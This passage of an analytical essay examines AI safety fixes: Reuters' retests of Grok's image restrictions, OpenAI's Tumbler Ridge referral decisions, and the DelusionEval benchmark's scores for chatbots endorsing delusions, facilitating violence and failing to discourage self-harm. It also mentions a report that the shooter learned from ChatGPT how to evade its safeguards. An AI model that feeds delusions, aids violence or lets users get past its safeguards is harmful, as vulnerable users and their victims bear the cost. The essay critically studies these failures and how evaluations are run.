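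The success rate for these prompts fell from 82% to 67%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The second round is still useful because the first took place on 14 to 16 January, when the restrictions might not yet have reached every user. By the second round, on 27 and 28 January, an incomplete rollout was a much weaker explanation for the prompts that still succeeded.

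Reuters also found that the public account was no longer producing nearly as many images as before. The restriction seems to have worked there, but the private chatbot continued to produce them. The fix looks better than it is because outsiders can count images on the public account but not those that people create privately and share elsewhere. Only xAI could establish whether the total had fallen or users had switched to the private chatbot.

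xAI did not explain the results. It repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies", according to the version of the story on LexisNexis, and neither X nor xAI would tell Reuters whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. Even if the second figure had been 5 out of 43, outsiders could not have known whether xAI had repaired the model, added a filter or blocked the reporters' accounts.

#### The regulators' response

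Some regulators reacted to the announcement before anyone had published a retest. The Independent reports that the British regulator Ofcom called the restrictions "a welcome development", and that officials in the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok. Ofcom kept its formal investigation open. The European Commission promised to assess the changes carefully and announced its own investigation into X on 26 January.

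A regulator could require a blocked service to pass a retest before lifting the block. It would write the prompts privately, enter them through the public account, the website and the app, and require that the service rarely comply with them on any of the three for several weeks. It should also include harmless requests, such as changing the background of a photo, so that a company could not pass just by switching off image editing on test days.

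### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that over several days in June 2025 she described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but managers decided against it.

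OpenAI's vice-president for global policy described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Software flagged the attacker's account in June, and people then reviewed it. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for telling the police. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account despite the ban. Detection therefore worked in June, but the decision not to tell the police and the system meant to keep banned users out both failed to prevent the attack.

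British Columbia disputes OpenAI's account of the decision. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the province sued the company in California in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral and that managers overruled them. No court has tested this claim. If managers did overrule a good recommendation, new criteria would help much less than if reviewers had correctly applied a bad rule.

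ChatGPT's replies may also be part of the cause. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist who obtained some of the conversations found that the attacker had learned from ChatGPT how to get around its safeguards. If so, a better referral rule would not fix this part of the problem.

#### The new referral policy

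O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new policy, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its software's thresholds.

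The claim that OpenAI would refer this account today is weak evidence for the new policy, because the company already knew the outcome. A better test would mix the June conversations with those of several hundred other banned users and ask reviewers who did not recognise any of them to apply the old and new criteria.

O'Leary's letter also dates the work with experts on the criteria to "several months" earlier, before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had previously banned, and might have contacted the police in time. The letter does not date each change, so it is unclear whether they were. Either way, a company that changes its referral rule should also apply the new rule to old cases. Canada's government asked for a similar review. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*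 reports that Sam Altman told the minister that reassessments had already begun, and that the minister asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures. No results of either review appear to be public.

#### The missing count of referrals

Before the change, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. The Inshorts article adds that some employees wanted more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the review process at length but gives no numbers.

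OpenAI does publish related counts. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, and its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 10 for the previous six months. The authorities approached OpenAI in these cases, so the increase does not show that OpenAI approached the police more often. The page also lists 126,597 reports of possible child exploitation that OpenAI sent to the American clearinghouse for such cases. A similar count of violence referrals would not identify anyone, and O'Leary had promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

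More referrals would not automatically be better. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 users a year over violence, and two of them will go on to attack someone. If the new criteria raise referrals from 20 to 200 and catch both attackers the old criteria missed, OpenAI will also refer 198 people who would never have attacked anyone. OpenAI has warned that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical post by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson. That concern is fair, and it is also a reason to publish the number of referrals and what the police concluded about them, because outsiders otherwise cannot judge whether the balance is right.

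### DelusionEval: turning harm into a repeatable test

Records of real harm can also be used to build the missing test. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot models on conversations with people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The transcripts came from an earlier study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which collected 391,562 messages from 19 people. Many of them belonged to a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o.

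The Stanford-led team cut the transcripts into excerpts of up to 20 messages and chose those that clearly showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. Software and eight researchers removed names and other identifying details. This left 589 conversation histories from 18 people.

The model under test receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. For the user's next message, the history contains the original chatbot's reply rather than the tested model's, so every model is tested on the same conversation. GPT-5.1 then judges whether each new reply shows the behaviour.

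| Share of replies that | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Facilitated violence | Discouraged self-harm (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 90.8% | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 50.0% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 24.2% | 3.2% | 28.3% |
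| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 58.2% | 13.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 14.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.8% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 did best on three of these four behaviours, but newer and larger models were not consistently safer. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rarely endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm. A company could make its model look much better or worse by reporting only one of these columns. The companies have since released newer models, so the table does not describe their current services.

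#### The fair baseline

GPT-4o produced most of the original replies, but when Moore and colleagues tested it again, the rate across four delusion-related behaviours was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. They expected a drop because they had deliberately selected harmful excerpts. The app's memory and hidden instructions, which the test left out, may also have made the original replies worse.

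A company that compared its new model with the original transcripts would therefore overstate its improvement. GPT-5.4's rate on the same behaviours was 15.6%, which is 82% lower than the rate in the transcripts but only 69% lower than GPT-4o's rate in the repeat, the fairer comparison. This is another reason for a company to keep a withdrawn model, so that it can run the old and new versions on the same test.

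#### Longer conversations

Even with GPT-5.4, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the model first read another 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. A fix that passes tests on short excerpts may therefore fail for people with the longest conversations, who are often the people in the reported cases.

#### Few people and old conversations

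The 589 histories are not independent, because each participant contributed between 3 and 99 excerpts. The test of whether a model facilitates violence uses conversations with only four people. When the researchers removed one participant at a time, the main comparisons between models kept their direction, so no single person determined those results. This check does not show that the results apply to other users. People who join a support group or speak to journalists may also differ from those who recover quietly or never recognise a delusion.

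The new models are also continuing old conversations. Before GPT-5.4 writes the last reply in an excerpt, another chatbot may have encouraged the user's belief in about nine earlier replies. If GPT-5.4 had written those replies too, the conversation might never have gone that far, in which case the test makes GPT-5.4 look worse than it is. GPT-5.4 could equally have caused a different kind of problem that the transcript doesn't contain.

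The judge makes mistakes too. In earlier checks, it agreed with the majority of human raters on about 80% of messages (kappa 0.51). It is an OpenAI model, and OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, so it would be worth rescoring the replies with another company's model. But favouritism is unlikely to explain the whole result, since GPT-4o is also an OpenAI model and scored badly.

These limits matter less when a company uses the method to check a specific fix. OpenAI can test whether its current model would still encourage the users in its own incident files without a representative sample, though it would need one to claim that such encouragement has become rare.

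### What a company can disclose

OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the attacker's chat history. Privacy is a serious reason for caution, because such conversations can identify relatives, classmates and other people who never agreed to appear in them. Removing identifying details is also hard. DelusionEval did not release its longer conversations because its researchers could not do this reliably. The paper is inconsistent about the short excerpts, saying in one place that the data is not being released and in others that it is available under an agreement. But privacy doesn't prevent a company from reporting when its software flagged an account, how many people reviewed it, what they recommended and who made the decision.

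OpenAI already publishes reports of this kind about other users, so it can evidently describe misuse in some detail when it chooses to. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes an OpenAI report on accounts the company had banned, including some linked to romance scams, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI published the report the day before O'Leary wrote to the minister.

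Disclosure could also help attackers. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker did learn from ChatGPT how to evade its safeguards, publishing the exact method before OpenAI had blocked it would be reckless. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. Detection thresholds may have to stay secret for longer. Publishing the share of banned test users who can open a second account would reveal much less to attackers, and would show whether the fix meant to keep banned users out had worked.

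Legal liability is harder to deal with, because a company's frank explanation of a fault can become evidence against it. American federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make one. The protection is much weaker for the investigation that led to the improvement, which is what outsiders most need. OpenAI nevertheless explained the GPT-4o failure within a week and admitted it had made the wrong decision. It has been far less open about Tumbler Ridge, where people died and dozens of claims are pending. No reporting law that now covers AI companies requires them to publish a retest, so the most serious failures may well have the least public evidence of repair.

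Even a heavily redacted record can be useful. Canadian news organisations went to court for police documents about the shooting and received hundreds of pages, much of them blacked out. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) still reported how the police responded. A redacted account from OpenAI could give the number of accounts banned over violence in the year before the shooting, how many its reviewers wanted to refer, how many referrals managers approved, and how many more accounts would be referred under the new criteria. If, for example, reviewers had recommended 60 referrals and managers had approved 20, outsiders would know to ask about the managers' decisions before accepting the new criteria as the fix.
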